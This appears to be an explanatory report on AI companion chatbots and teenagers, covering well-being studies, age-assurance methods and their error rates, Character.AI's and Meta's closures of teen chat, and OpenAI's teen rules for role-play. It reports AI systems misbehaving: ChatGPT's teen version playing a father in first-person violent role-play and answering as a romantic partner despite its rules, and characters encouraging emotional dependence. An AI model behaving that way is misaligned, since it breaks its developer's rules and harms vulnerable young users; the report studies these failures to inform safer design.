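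The same review covers a study of Chinese college students in which depression was linked to using AI for companionship but not to using it for learning. This could be because unhappy people look for company, or because using AI for companionship is more harmful than using it for learning.

### Longer studies of adults

Adults have taken part in longer studies, with mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the characters at the start was not directly linked to their later well-being. But people who were still heavily involved after a year had slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for initial well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person.

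In Zhang and colleagues' data, people whose involvement was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) above average had well-being about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which is a very small difference. Lost time with other people accounted for about 0.02 of that, and the rest could be due to chance. The lost time therefore explains less of the lower well-being than Zhang and colleagues argue, as they consider it the main explanation.

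The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with that year's chatbot use and well-being. A person might have turned to a character after their closest friend moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and heavier users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who left.

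Findings can even depend on which questions a study uses to measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

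*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reported mixed results within one group. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely in one comparison, but they were also more anxious about socialising, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Both effects might be real, since a student could feel better at first but later find it harder to join a conversation.

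Randomised trials avoid the main problem because they assign people to use the chatbot at random. De Freitas describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Kirk and colleagues' larger British trial also found no improvement in emotional or social health.

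These null results are evidence against the claim that AI companions quickly make the average person lonelier, but they are less informative about teenagers who role-play for hours. A trial that assigned grieving children to a despairing character would expose them to the suspected danger, and no ethics committee should allow that.

### Rare and serious harm

Suicide is especially hard to study because it is rare. Suppose that one teenager in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, and that using an AI character doubles the risk. If researchers followed 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users for a year, they would expect two deaths among the users and one among the non-users. Chance often produces a difference of one death, so even a study this large would probably miss a doubling of the risk.

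Researchers can instead study more common outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts or whether a teenager asks an adult for help. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people to see how chatbot conversations affected either outcome, and none that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots about suicide risk. Maheux (2026) studied young people's AI use with passive sensing, in which a device records what people do so that researchers needn't rely on their memory. Maheux also calls for research that combines such records with measures of well-being. That would at least show whether a teenager's mood usually falls before or after a long night of talking with a character.

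Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a character comforts 99 teenagers slightly and makes one suicidal, the average effect may still be positive. A trial of 183 people might include only one or two who react that badly, or none, so its overall result would barely change. So the null findings from adults and the families' accounts can both be true.

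## Age checks and closing open-ended chat to minors

No service can tell in advance which few teenagers a character will harm, so some services have restricted everyone under 18. To do this, they need age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport.

### Four ways to establish an age

The table lists the main methods, starting with the least intrusive.

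| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated birth date | A date typed at sign-up | An unchecked age | A child types an earlier year. | Very little |
| Estimate from behaviour | Topics, times of use, choice of characters, age of the account | A guess, such as "probably under 18" | An adult has teenage interests, or a new account offers few clues. | A profile based partly on private conversations |
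| Face estimate | A live selfie or short video | An estimated age | A 17-year-old looks 19. | The user's face |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie for comparison | A date of birth | The user has no document or borrows one. | Legal name, face and birth date |

Until recently, companion apps asked for little more than a birth date. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to describe their safeguards. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that over the previous three months the four apps had relied on a stated age, an app-store rating or both. The ratings added little, because Apple's store applied its age checks only if parental controls were on. In a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 5% had used an AI companion or assistant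 intended for adults. Still, asking for a birth date gives honest teenagers the safer version without requiring them to show their face.

Parents could also set a child's age once, on the device. In the think-tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes a "child flag" that phones and computers would send to apps and websites. Chatbot companies then wouldn't need to collect more personal data. But the flag would be optional, so it wouldn't protect a child whose parents never turned it on.

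When a service estimates age from behaviour, the user doesn't have to do anything at first. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, changes in use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists general topics of conversation. If these signals suggest that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to its teen version, which restricts content including sexual, romantic and violent role-play. ChatGPT also defaults to a safer version when there is too little information.

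Adults whom the model wrongly classifies as minors can verify their age with a live selfie or a photo of an identity document. An outside company, Persona, checks the image, deletes it within seven days and sends OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

According to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, Character.AI's age model classifies users by the types of characters they talk to and by other data from the site and third parties. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reports that users classified as under 18 move to the restricted version immediately. To return to the full version, they send Persona a selfie, and then an identity document if the selfie is inconclusive. Persona's *Verifying Age* recommends this order, with the easiest check first, because no single technology is perfectly accurate for everyone.

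Role-play probably makes it harder to infer age from behaviour. A 15-year-old playing a 300-year-old vampire may write little that sounds like a teenager, while a teacher writing a school drama may look like a pupil. OpenAI admits its predictions are "not perfect", but neither company appears to have published error rates. The Youth AI Safety Institute's results are not reassuring, since ChatGPT never switched the institute's adult-registered test accounts to teen mode.

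Face checks fail most easily near the age limit, because people look much the same just before and just after they turn eighteen. The checks usually include a liveness test, which confirms that a real person is in front of the camera. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that some users of the gaming site Roblox have complained of inaccurate estimates, and that many people are uncomfortable giving a large technology company their passport or driving licence. Promises to delete users' data don't satisfy everyone. One poster in Namvarpour and colleagues' Reddit study left a platform that asked to verify their face, because they feared hackers or being identified.

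### What the errors add up to

Even a fairly accurate model makes a lot of mistakes when it judges a million people. Suppose a service has one million accounts, and 10% belong to minors. Its model detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any service:

- Of the 100,000 minors, the model finds 90,000 and misses 10,000.
- Of the 900,000 adults, it wrongly flags 45,000.
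- It flags 135,000 accounts in all, so a third of the flagged users are adults.

The model gives each account a score, and the service chooses the threshold score at which it treats someone as a minor. A lower threshold flags more minors, but also more adults, as the next table shows. The table again uses invented rates, with 70%, 90% and 97% of minors flagged, and 1%, 5% and 15% of adults.

| Threshold | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
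| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one flags 7,000 more minors but also 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. The proportion of flagged users who are adults also depends on how many accounts belong to minors. If only 2% did, the middle threshold would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged users would be adults.

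A second check corrects some of these errors but introduces others. Suppose all 135,000 people flagged at the middle threshold take a selfie test that clears 90% of the adults and mistakenly clears 5% of the minors. Then 40,500 adults regain adult access, but so do 4,500 minors, which raises the number of minors with adult access from 10,000 to 14,500.

The best threshold for flagging a user as a minor depends on what happens to the user next. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses some kinds of role-play but keeps the assistant. On Character.AI, the same mistake ends all open-ended chat, perhaps with a character the person has talked to for years. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes an even stricter system, in which only adults may use Claude and Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor until the user proves they are an adult.

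Meta's recent settlement with 48 US states, over claims that Instagram and Facebook harmed children's mental health, addresses one of the two errors, mistaking a minor for an adult. ABC News reports that the settlement sets goals for how often Meta's systems may make this error and requires regular outside audits. The easiest way to meet such a goal is to lower the threshold for classifying a user as a minor, which would put more adults in teen accounts or make them prove their age.

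### How Character.AI closed its chats

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower that limit over the following weeks, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). The company already faced several lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency.

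Character.AI's stated reason for the closure went beyond harmful content. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes a company statement saying that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* also reports that, according to Anand, the service had about 20 million monthly users, less than 10% of whom gave an age under 18. The closure would affect up to two million users who had said they were under 18, plus any other minors the age model identified.

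Teenagers could still make videos and use a new feature called Stories. Particle News' *CharacterAI finalizes teen chat ban launches guided stories experience* explains that they choose two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then decide what happens at each branch of the plot. This format makes it harder for a teenager to form a private relationship with a character, but also harder to write about a parent's death, which some users of open-ended chat had found helpful.

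Open-ended chat closed to minors at different times in different countries. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the closure began in the United States on 24 November. The new age checks then covered only US accounts, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025), so a teenager elsewhere who had given a false birth date would not have faced them. Australia got age checks in early 2026, and eSafety, the regulator, dates the end of under-18 chat there to the same period. However, its guide for parents, *Character.AI*, gives 25 November 2025.

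Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Character.AI's age model or an estimate of how many minors still chat there. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says the service asks only for a birth date, which users can easily falsify. The guide may predate the checks. Megan Garcia, the first parent to sue the company, said in October 2025 that its plan was meaningless unless it explained how the checks would work, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Because the company is now bankrupt, it may never fully explain them.

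### Meta's pause

Meta withdrew its characters from teenagers two months later. In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, by the heads of Instagram and Meta's AI work (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), described a plan to let parents block individual characters or turn them all off. On 23 January 2026, Meta updated the article to say it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause applied to anyone who had given a teenage birthday and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its age model. Both groups could still use Meta's general AI assistant.

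Meta called the pause temporary but gave no end date, and does not appear to have announced the characters' return. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the new characters will stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. This is a smaller change than it seems, because Meta had already said in October that teenagers could talk only to characters focused on those subjects.

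Companies have continued to release other products for young people. In October 2026, Meta launched Waddle World, an app in which children raise an AI pet (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*). Raising a pet is different from chatting with a boyfriend character, but it may appeal to the same urge to care for something that seems to need it.

### The case for closing open-ended chat

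The main argument for a ban is that the harm may come from the relationship itself, which better filters wouldn't prevent. A filter can remove a sexual message, but it has nothing to remove when a character is kind, remembers everything and gradually becomes the only one a teenager confides in. The tests on Replika showed that a supportive reply could be dangerous.

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use Character.AI, arguing that minors' stage of development makes them more susceptible to harm from social companions. It saw positive behaviour in its tests but found no experience with the service that was purely beneficial.

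Limits also need staff to maintain them, and companion apps employ few. eSafety's inquiry found that Character.AI had 37 staff working on safety in September 2025, roughly one for every 540,000 monthly users. Nomi had seven employees, none dedicated to safety. Chub AI also had no dedicated safety staff and did not check users' messages for self-harm. A company with so few safety staff is unlikely to notice that a bereaved boy's role-play has become more hopeless over six weeks, but it could stop offering him that kind of role-play.

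A ban on open-ended chat for minors is easier to check than a promise that characters will talk to them carefully. An inspector can use a teenager's account to see whether the chat is blocked. Testing whether a character limits emotional dependence would take weeks of conversation and a lot of judgement.

None of these arguments is evidence that a ban improves teenagers' lives. No study appears to have compared users' moods, sleep or friendships before and after either closure. The long-term studies haven't shown that AI companions harm the average user, so the case for a ban depends on protecting a minority of unknown size.

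### The case for narrower limits

Ambrose opposes bans for all minors and age checks for all users, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. The report's alternatives include parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and measures against the misuse of fictional characters popular with children. The report also opposes legal time limits and general restrictions on content.

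Some posters in Namvarpour and colleagues' study wanted something similar. One wrote that many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, not mainly for sexual content. Another recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Such a block would probably work fairly well, since a written instruction prevented most romantic and sexual failures in the SAFE-Teen tests.

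The same instruction did not help with indirect signs of suicide risk, which is the strongest evidence against relying on narrow limits alone. Parental controls also have gaps. McBain and colleagues' survey suggests that parents may not know their child confides in a chatbot, and a teenager abused by a parent can't count on that parent to choose the right settings.

Time limits are a compromise between a ban and unrestricted chat. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Meta's settlement limits minors to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and blocks their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, objected that two hours of something harmful is still harmful, comparing it to a daily allowance of cigarettes. The comparison seems too strong for AI characters, since most of the measured effects on adults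 are small. A night-time block would at least protect some sleep, but it would also close the chat when a distressed teenager may have nobody else awake to talk to.

The case for closing open-ended chat to minors is stronger for small companion apps than for general assistants. A general assistant has many uses besides role-play, so OpenAI can restrict romantic scenes and still help with algebra. A companion app built around open-ended relationships has less to offer without them, and its owner may not have the staff to supervise them.

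### When a character disappears

The decision to end teen chat upset many of the minors it was meant to protect. Futurism found self-described minors who were sad, angry and worried, and who blamed parents, developers or one another. One wrote, "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers over anything."

One poster in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had relied on an app to cope with mental health problems, then lost access for being under 18. It's unclear from the post whether the app helped, but even if it didn't, the teenager needed another way to cope.

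Some users react strongly to outages and updates, even when the loss is accidental. One poster described a panic attack after waking up to find a site unavailable. After an update changed a character's personality, another said the character was dead. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, a user compared the change to an unwanted breakup. OpenAI later restored the old model for paying users. These reactions support both sides of the argument over bans, because they suggest that dependence can be serious and that ending it suddenly can hurt.

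Some users respond by trying to continue the relationship elsewhere. One poster built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool because waiting for access had become intolerable. There appear to be no published figures on how many teenagers changed apps after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, or where they went.

The services that minors turn to instead could be less safe. During the period that eSafety examined, Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in a message. Chai and Nomi did not, and Chub AI did not look for self-harm at all, so a teenager who left Character.AI for any of the three would have lost that safeguard. When Chub AI blocked explicit characters in Australia, it displayed a message suggesting a way around the block.

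Regulators can reduce this problem by covering the whole market. After eSafety's inquiry, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai ended free chat there and Nomi promised further age checks. eSafety welcomed these moves. However, requiring a subscription is a weak age check, because a 16-year-old may have a bank card.

### Ending access gradually

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the closure of open-ended chat to minors a good first step. But Nolan reports that she also criticised the company for not addressing the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young users who had come to depend on it. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice and reduced the time allowed, and Particle News mentions short extensions for some heavy users. The company's website also lists mental health services and other creative activities. These measures don't ensure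 that a teenager has someone to talk to when the chats end.

Namvarpour and colleagues review research that treats the end of an AI relationship as something to plan, with notice, support and a way to keep the conversations. For Sam, the bereaved 15-year-old who visits Ines's shop every night, a careful closure might go like this:

1. A month ahead, the service tells Sam when the chats will end and why. The message comes from the company and not from Ines, who might protest or make him feel guilty.
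2. His daily limit falls in small steps, and the service warns him before each session ends.
3. He can write an ending to the story and download it.
4. The service asks whom he could talk to about his father, and offers a helpline and local bereavement support.
5. After the closure, his account still opens, and the links to help still work.

Nobody appears to have tested whether this sequence reduces distress. Gradual reduction might help Sam find other company, or it might give him a month to dread the last day. Downloading the story is also risky, because he could give it to another chatbot and recreate the version of Ines who says that grief never eases. If the conversations have already become dangerous, the service should stop the story at once and help him reach a person.

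### What an age can't show

With a perfect age check, Sam, who is grieving, would lose open-ended chat, and so would a cheerful 17-year-old who uses characters to write comedy. The check would also treat a suicidal 18-year-old the same as a healthy one.

ChatGPT moves users out of its teen version when a verified birth date shows that they have turned 18. If Sam's mother died the week before his 18th birthday, he would lose the teen protections just as he became more vulnerable. Jain told Bloomberg that adults are also susceptible to manipulation by these products, and that an age limit does not change the incentives behind their design.

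A service could try to estimate vulnerability as well as age, but it would have to search private conversations for signs of depression, abuse or bereavement. A wrong guess would reveal or imply much more about a user than a wrong age would, and fiction would again confuse the model, as fight scenes set off the moderation tool in the Australian field study. Protecting the minors an age check misses and the young adults it lets through therefore depends on what the characters are allowed to say and do.

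## Limits on what characters may be and say

Ines, the fictional clock repairer, starts as a description someone typed into a form. A service can reject that description, add stricter rules that override it, train the model that plays the character, screen messages to and from the character, and control what Ines remembers. These limits act on different text, so each misses things that another might stop.

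### Where a limit can act

| Place | What it can stop | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review when someone publishes a character | A teacher character described as attracted to pupils | Anything the model makes up during the chat |
| Instructions above the character's own | Romance with a user the service knows is under 18 | Indirect hints of suicide, and minors the service takes for adults |
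| Training | Requests similar to those in the training examples | Unusual situations and slow changes over weeks |
| Filters on messages and replies | Explicit sexual text | A jealous remark with no explicit words in it |
| Rules for memory | A stored note about the user's loss becoming the character's loss | The same link made from the last few messages |

A character can be reviewed before a child meets it. Yu and colleagues interviewed parents and specialists in developmental psychology, who suggested age ratings like those for films, so that a character from an R-rated horror film would also be rated R. The interviewees also wanted to know what the creator had designed the character to do, and the researchers proposed a card listing its age, tone and likely behaviour. But a description can mislead a reviewer who reads only the character's profile. One interviewee pointed to a character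 that gave its age as 14 but talked like an adult grooming a child.

Developers can use filters to check what is said in a conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI published six teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, its filtering model that other developers can download. One covers romantic or violent role-play. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a developer gives the model a written policy, and the model checks whether a text breaks it. The developer can filter messages as they arrive or search stored ones later.

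A small company with a companion app could use these policies instead of writing its own. All six cover types of content, such as graphic violence, but a teenager can become dependent on a character that never produces such content. The research group everyone.AI has therefore written an additional policy on exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI calls its six policies a starting point and advises developers to combine them with other safeguards.

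### When a character's instructions break a safety rule

A model that receives several sets of instructions needs to know which one wins. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks them in this order:

1. **Root rules** mostly prohibit serious harm, and nothing in a conversation can override them.
2. **System rules** come from OpenAI and can vary with the user's age.
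3. **Developer instructions** come from the company that built the app.
4. **User instructions** come from the person chatting.
5. **Guidelines** are defaults that the context alone can change.

A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. But a persona can't override root or system rules, because the *Model Spec* tells the model not to let a role-played persona change how it applies them.

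Suppose Ines's description says that she repairs clocks, hates being rushed and tells lonely visitors that only she understands them. Sam, the bereaved 15-year-old, opens the chat, and the service has marked him as under 18. A rule against encouraging emotional dependence overrides her last trait. The model should drop that trait and keep the other two, so the role-play can continue.

Ranking developer instructions above user messages works less well when strangers write the characters. If an app passes a stranger's character description to the model as a developer instruction, that description outranks Sam's messages. By rank alone, "Ines never stops flirting" would override Sam's "please stop". The app needs a rule ranked above both that the flirting always ends when a user asks for it to stop.

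The model's earlier replies have no authority. If Ines promised last month to be Sam's girlfriend, the model has no duty to keep that promise, though it may still influence the next reply.

### OpenAI's rules for users under 18

OpenAI added its first principles for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
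- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults.
- Be clear about what to expect.

The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the rules. According to Fox News, the rules required models to avoid immersive romantic role-play, first-person intimacy, and sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic.

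The August 2026 revision also covers how ChatGPT talks about itself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, and implying that it has feelings or consciousness. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for the "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

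The rules in the table below are OpenAI's, and the examples are invented. The last column interprets the rules' wording, which could be read in other ways.

| Rule for users under 18 | A reply it excludes | A reply it seems to allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No immersive romantic role-play | "I take your hand. I've waited all day for you." | Advice on asking a classmate out |
| No first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic | "I draw my sword and run at you." | Help with a short story that contains a sword fight |
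| No suggestion of personal feelings for the user | "I missed you." | "Lots of people would be upset by that." |
| No implied body | "I'm sitting right beside you." | A description of the room in a story |
| No claim of consciousness | "I lie awake thinking about things." | An explanation of what philosophers mean by consciousness |

The ban on an implied body fits awkwardly with role-play, because a character like Ines has hands, uses a screwdriver and pulls up a chair. Read strictly, the ban would let a teenager write about her with ChatGPT but not have ChatGPT speak as her in any scene where she moves. On a looser reading, the gestures belong to Ines, and the rule only stops ChatGPT from claiming a body of its own.

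Setting an order of authority doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave. Training may lag behind a new rule, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test after the launch in which testers asked for a role-play about a father and daughter at a carnival when a shooting begins. ChatGPT promised to keep the violence non-graphic and then played the father in the first person, although the rule prohibits such scenes even without graphic detail.

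The second example concerns romance. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" and refused explicit sexual role-play throughout. But when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner. That question assumes a romantic relationship without using any romantic words, so a limit on kissing will not cover it.

ChatGPT's settings can also work against its rules. Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) that teenagers can make its tone friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. They argued that a warm voice may affect a teenager emotionally whatever ChatGPT says about its own nature. Kim and colleagues' experiment with warmer wording supports this argument.

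### What other companies restrict

Other large providers have mainly limited who may chat with a character and what about.

| Company | Minors' access | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | From 13, in the teen version of ChatGPT | How the model speaks about itself and the user |
| Anthropic | None to Claude, its assistant | Age |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat since late 2025 | A fixed format, with choices at each branch of a plot |
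| Meta | Paused in January 2026 | Before the pause, a list of subjects such as sport and hobbies |

Besides setting an age limit, Anthropic trains Claude using a written "constitution" of behavioural principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules.

Meta's list of subjects is easy to explain to parents, but it doesn't restrict the relationship between a character and a child. A football coach character could talk only about football and still tell a boy that his real coach doesn't appreciate him. OpenAI's rules would cover that remark whatever the subject, though a tester would find violations harder to spot.

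Written rules can also permit harm. In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on Meta's internal guidelines for its AI characters. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the report, the guidelines allowed the characters to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

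A character that flirted with a child under those guidelines was working as intended, and better training would have made it follow them more closely. OpenAI argues for publishing rules partly so that outsiders can tell whether bad behaviour is a mistake or follows the rules. A published rule can still be a bad one, but parents can object to it without waiting for a leak.

### What parents and specialists would allow

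The adults Yu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about romantic role-play. Twelve considered it acceptable under some conditions, and six others thought it wrong for anyone under 18. Those who accepted it compared it to fan fiction or teen romance novels and saw it as practice without the risks of a real relationship.

They judged a scene by several things besides its content:

- **The user's age.** Crushes and flirting seemed fine at 12 or 13. Some would allow kissing from about 14, others only at 18. There was strong agreement against explicit sex for any minor.
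- **The character's age.** An adult character courting a teenager alarmed them even when nothing explicit happened, because it could make grooming seem normal.
- **Who leads.** They worried more when the character introduced touching or romance than when the young person did.
- **What the character teaches.** One told a young person "Don't tell anyone", and another encouraged lying to parents.

They disagreed less about emotional support. They accepted a character that listened, suggested a way to cope or helped a teenager put a feeling into words. One mother was comfortable with the kind of advice her child might get from a friend or a Google search, but not with a character that formed an emotional bond.

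The interviewees also disliked flat refusals, which might frustrate teenagers or send them elsewhere. One suggested that a character in a bedroom scene could remember his honour and leave the room. This kind of "soft stop" ends the scene but lets the story continue. It suits an unwanted romance better than a crisis, where a teenager needs to know that the conversation is no longer fiction and is now about their own safety.

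These opinions come from a small group of Americans recruited online, and the researchers didn't ask young people what they thought of the limits. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a two-day workshop where AI companies, child-safety organisations and researchers reached a firmer conclusion about romance. They agreed that AI systems should never be romantic with under-18s, even in role-play. They reasoned that the possible harm was large and that young people could get the benefits in other ways.

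The two groups may disagree more about what teenagers would lose under a ban than about the danger. Most of Yu and colleagues' interviewees valued being able to practice for first love in private. If friends, novels and awkward real conversations serve that purpose well enough, most teenagers would lose little, though a shy or isolated teenager may have fewer of these alternatives and would lose more.

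### From tool to friend on a sliding scale

Many replies are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, so the workshop placed them on a scale from tool-like to relationship-like. Groups wrote several answers to the same message to see what changed an answer's position on the scale. In one exercise, a teenager has fought with a best friend who gets jealous of her other friends.

| | Tool-like reply | Relationship-like reply |
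| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Goes straight to the advice | Says it is sorry and that it is "here with you" |
| Claimed past | None | "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" |
| Advice | Talk calmly and set a boundary if the jealousy continues | The same |
| Ending | Suggests a trusted adult if the teenager feels stuck | Asks what the friend said next and offers to plan the answer |

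Participants consistently judged the second reply riskier, although its advice was sound. Neugnot-Cerioli describes the claimed past as an invented backstory that creates false common ground, a mild form of mirroring.

The exercise was meant to keep the advice the same in both replies, but the second leaves out the trusted adult. Because the warmth, backstory and ending also change together, the exercise can't be used to tell which of them worried people most. No one measured how teenagers respond to the two versions either. Developers can still use the exercise to reduce each cue separately, for example by removing the false memory without making the reply cold.

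The workshop also agreed that a system should not agree with everything a user says, discourage users from leaving, or claim to be the only one who understands them. It did not settle the two questions that matter most for Ines: whether a character in a story may claim physical sensations, and whether companion apps and interactive characters should meet the same standards as other systems.

### Safer backstories and memories

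When a character's backstory mirrors a teenager's own life, the teenager may bond more strongly with the character and lose the emotional distance that makes the story bearable. Designers could reduce that risk in at least five ways.

| Design choice | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No invented shared trauma | Partly adopted | OpenAI's 2026 rules appear to exclude it when ChatGPT speaks as itself. No trial has tested the limit with minors. |
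| No copying of the user's disclosures into the character's past | Proposed | None |
| A story of coping in place of despair | Tested once, with 26 adult women | A chatbot that claimed to have recovered from their illness gave some of them hope and left at least one feeling worse. |
| No imitation of people the user knows | Proposed | Only users' own accounts of comfort and fear |
| Structured stories that end | Adopted by Character.AI | No published results on young people's wellbeing |

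Keeping characters from claiming human experiences needs no new technology. In a study of replies to dementia carers, GPT-4o-mini generally comforted the carers without claiming to share their experience. But a written rule may not be enough. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version would play "Never Have I Ever", a game about one's own past, without consistently saying that it had no experiences.

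Keeping Sam's life out of Ines's past would mean changing how the service stores notes. It could work like this:

1. The service labels every note with the person it concerns, either Sam or Ines.
2. An instruction lets the model use Sam's notes to respond to him, but never as a source for Ines's history.
3. When the model invents a new fact about Ines, a classifier compares it with Sam's notes before the service saves it.
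4. If Ines has suddenly lost a father too, the service discards the fact, and a filter stops similar claims in later replies.

Step 3 protects only the stored memory. The model could still give Ines a dead father in its next reply, because Sam's message about his own father is in the conversation. To prevent this, the filter would have to check replies before Sam sees them, and it would sometimes block a harmless coincidence.

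Ines needs to remember that Sam's father died, or she could hurt Sam by asking what his dad is doing this weekend. A memory system that refused to store painful facts would make that mistake possible. OpenAI treats memory as part of the product and not of the *Model Spec*, so even good rules for the model leave the choice of what she remembers to whoever builds the memory system.

A character who has recovered from the same loss might discourage Sam, so Ines could instead have coped with a different trouble, such as her failed exam. That would give him an example without inviting comparison, but it is also untested.

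A ban on characters based on real people is easier to enforce for celebrities than for anyone Sam knows. A service can keep a list of famous names, and Yu and colleagues' interviewees worried about characters based on actors and politicians. But that list would not include Sam's father, his ex-girlfriend or the boy who bullies him. The service would have to recognise a request such as "talk like my dad did", and even then Sam could avoid detection by describing his father's habits under another name.

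An ending is simpler to build. The story closes once the watch runs again and the sailor's daughter gets her letter. Some interviewees also suggested timed chats that would hand over to the neutral "lobby" character. But a timer can interrupt Sam in the middle of a sentence about his father, while a plot can prepare him for the last scene.

### What writers and grieving teenagers would lose

The ban on first-person violence covers much ordinary play, including fantasy duels, detective stories and battles with dragons. A teenager can still ask for a fight scene in prose, but reading about a duel is different from role-playing one. The case for banning mild violence in role-play is much weaker than the case for banning sexual scenes, and none of the evidence on attachment or suicide depends on such violence.

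Limits on what a character says to the user restrict a story less than limits on who the character may be. Ines can hate her brother, lie to the harbour master and weep at a funeral, and the plot doesn't suffer if she never tells Sam, the user, that she needs him. A rule about such statements also works across genres, because a vampire, a coach and a clock repairer can all make them. The rule will sometimes be hard to apply, since Sam may be playing a lonely apprentice whom Ines is supposed to need.

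Rules about grief need finer distinctions than a filter usually makes. A ban on bereaved characters would remove the despairing Ines, but also the sailor's daughter, who might help Sam work out what he would like someone to tell him. A ban on imitating the dead would deny some users a comfort they value. As a compromise, the model could help Sam write to his father without answering in his father's voice. Sam could still say the things he never told his father, and no invented replies could mix with his memories. Nobody appears to have tested whether mourners would find that enough.

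Limits on characters could also make it harder for teenagers to explore their gender or sexuality. Parents in Yu and colleagues' study tended to prefer characters that reinforced the family's values, while the specialists preferred ones that let young people consider several views. The researchers suggest settings that each family can adjust. If a teenager finds it easier to try new pronouns with a character than with a person, a parent's setting could remove the only place where that felt possible. A narrower control that restricts sexual content but not names, pronouns or questions about identity would avoid most of that loss.

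## Recognising a crisis and stepping out of character

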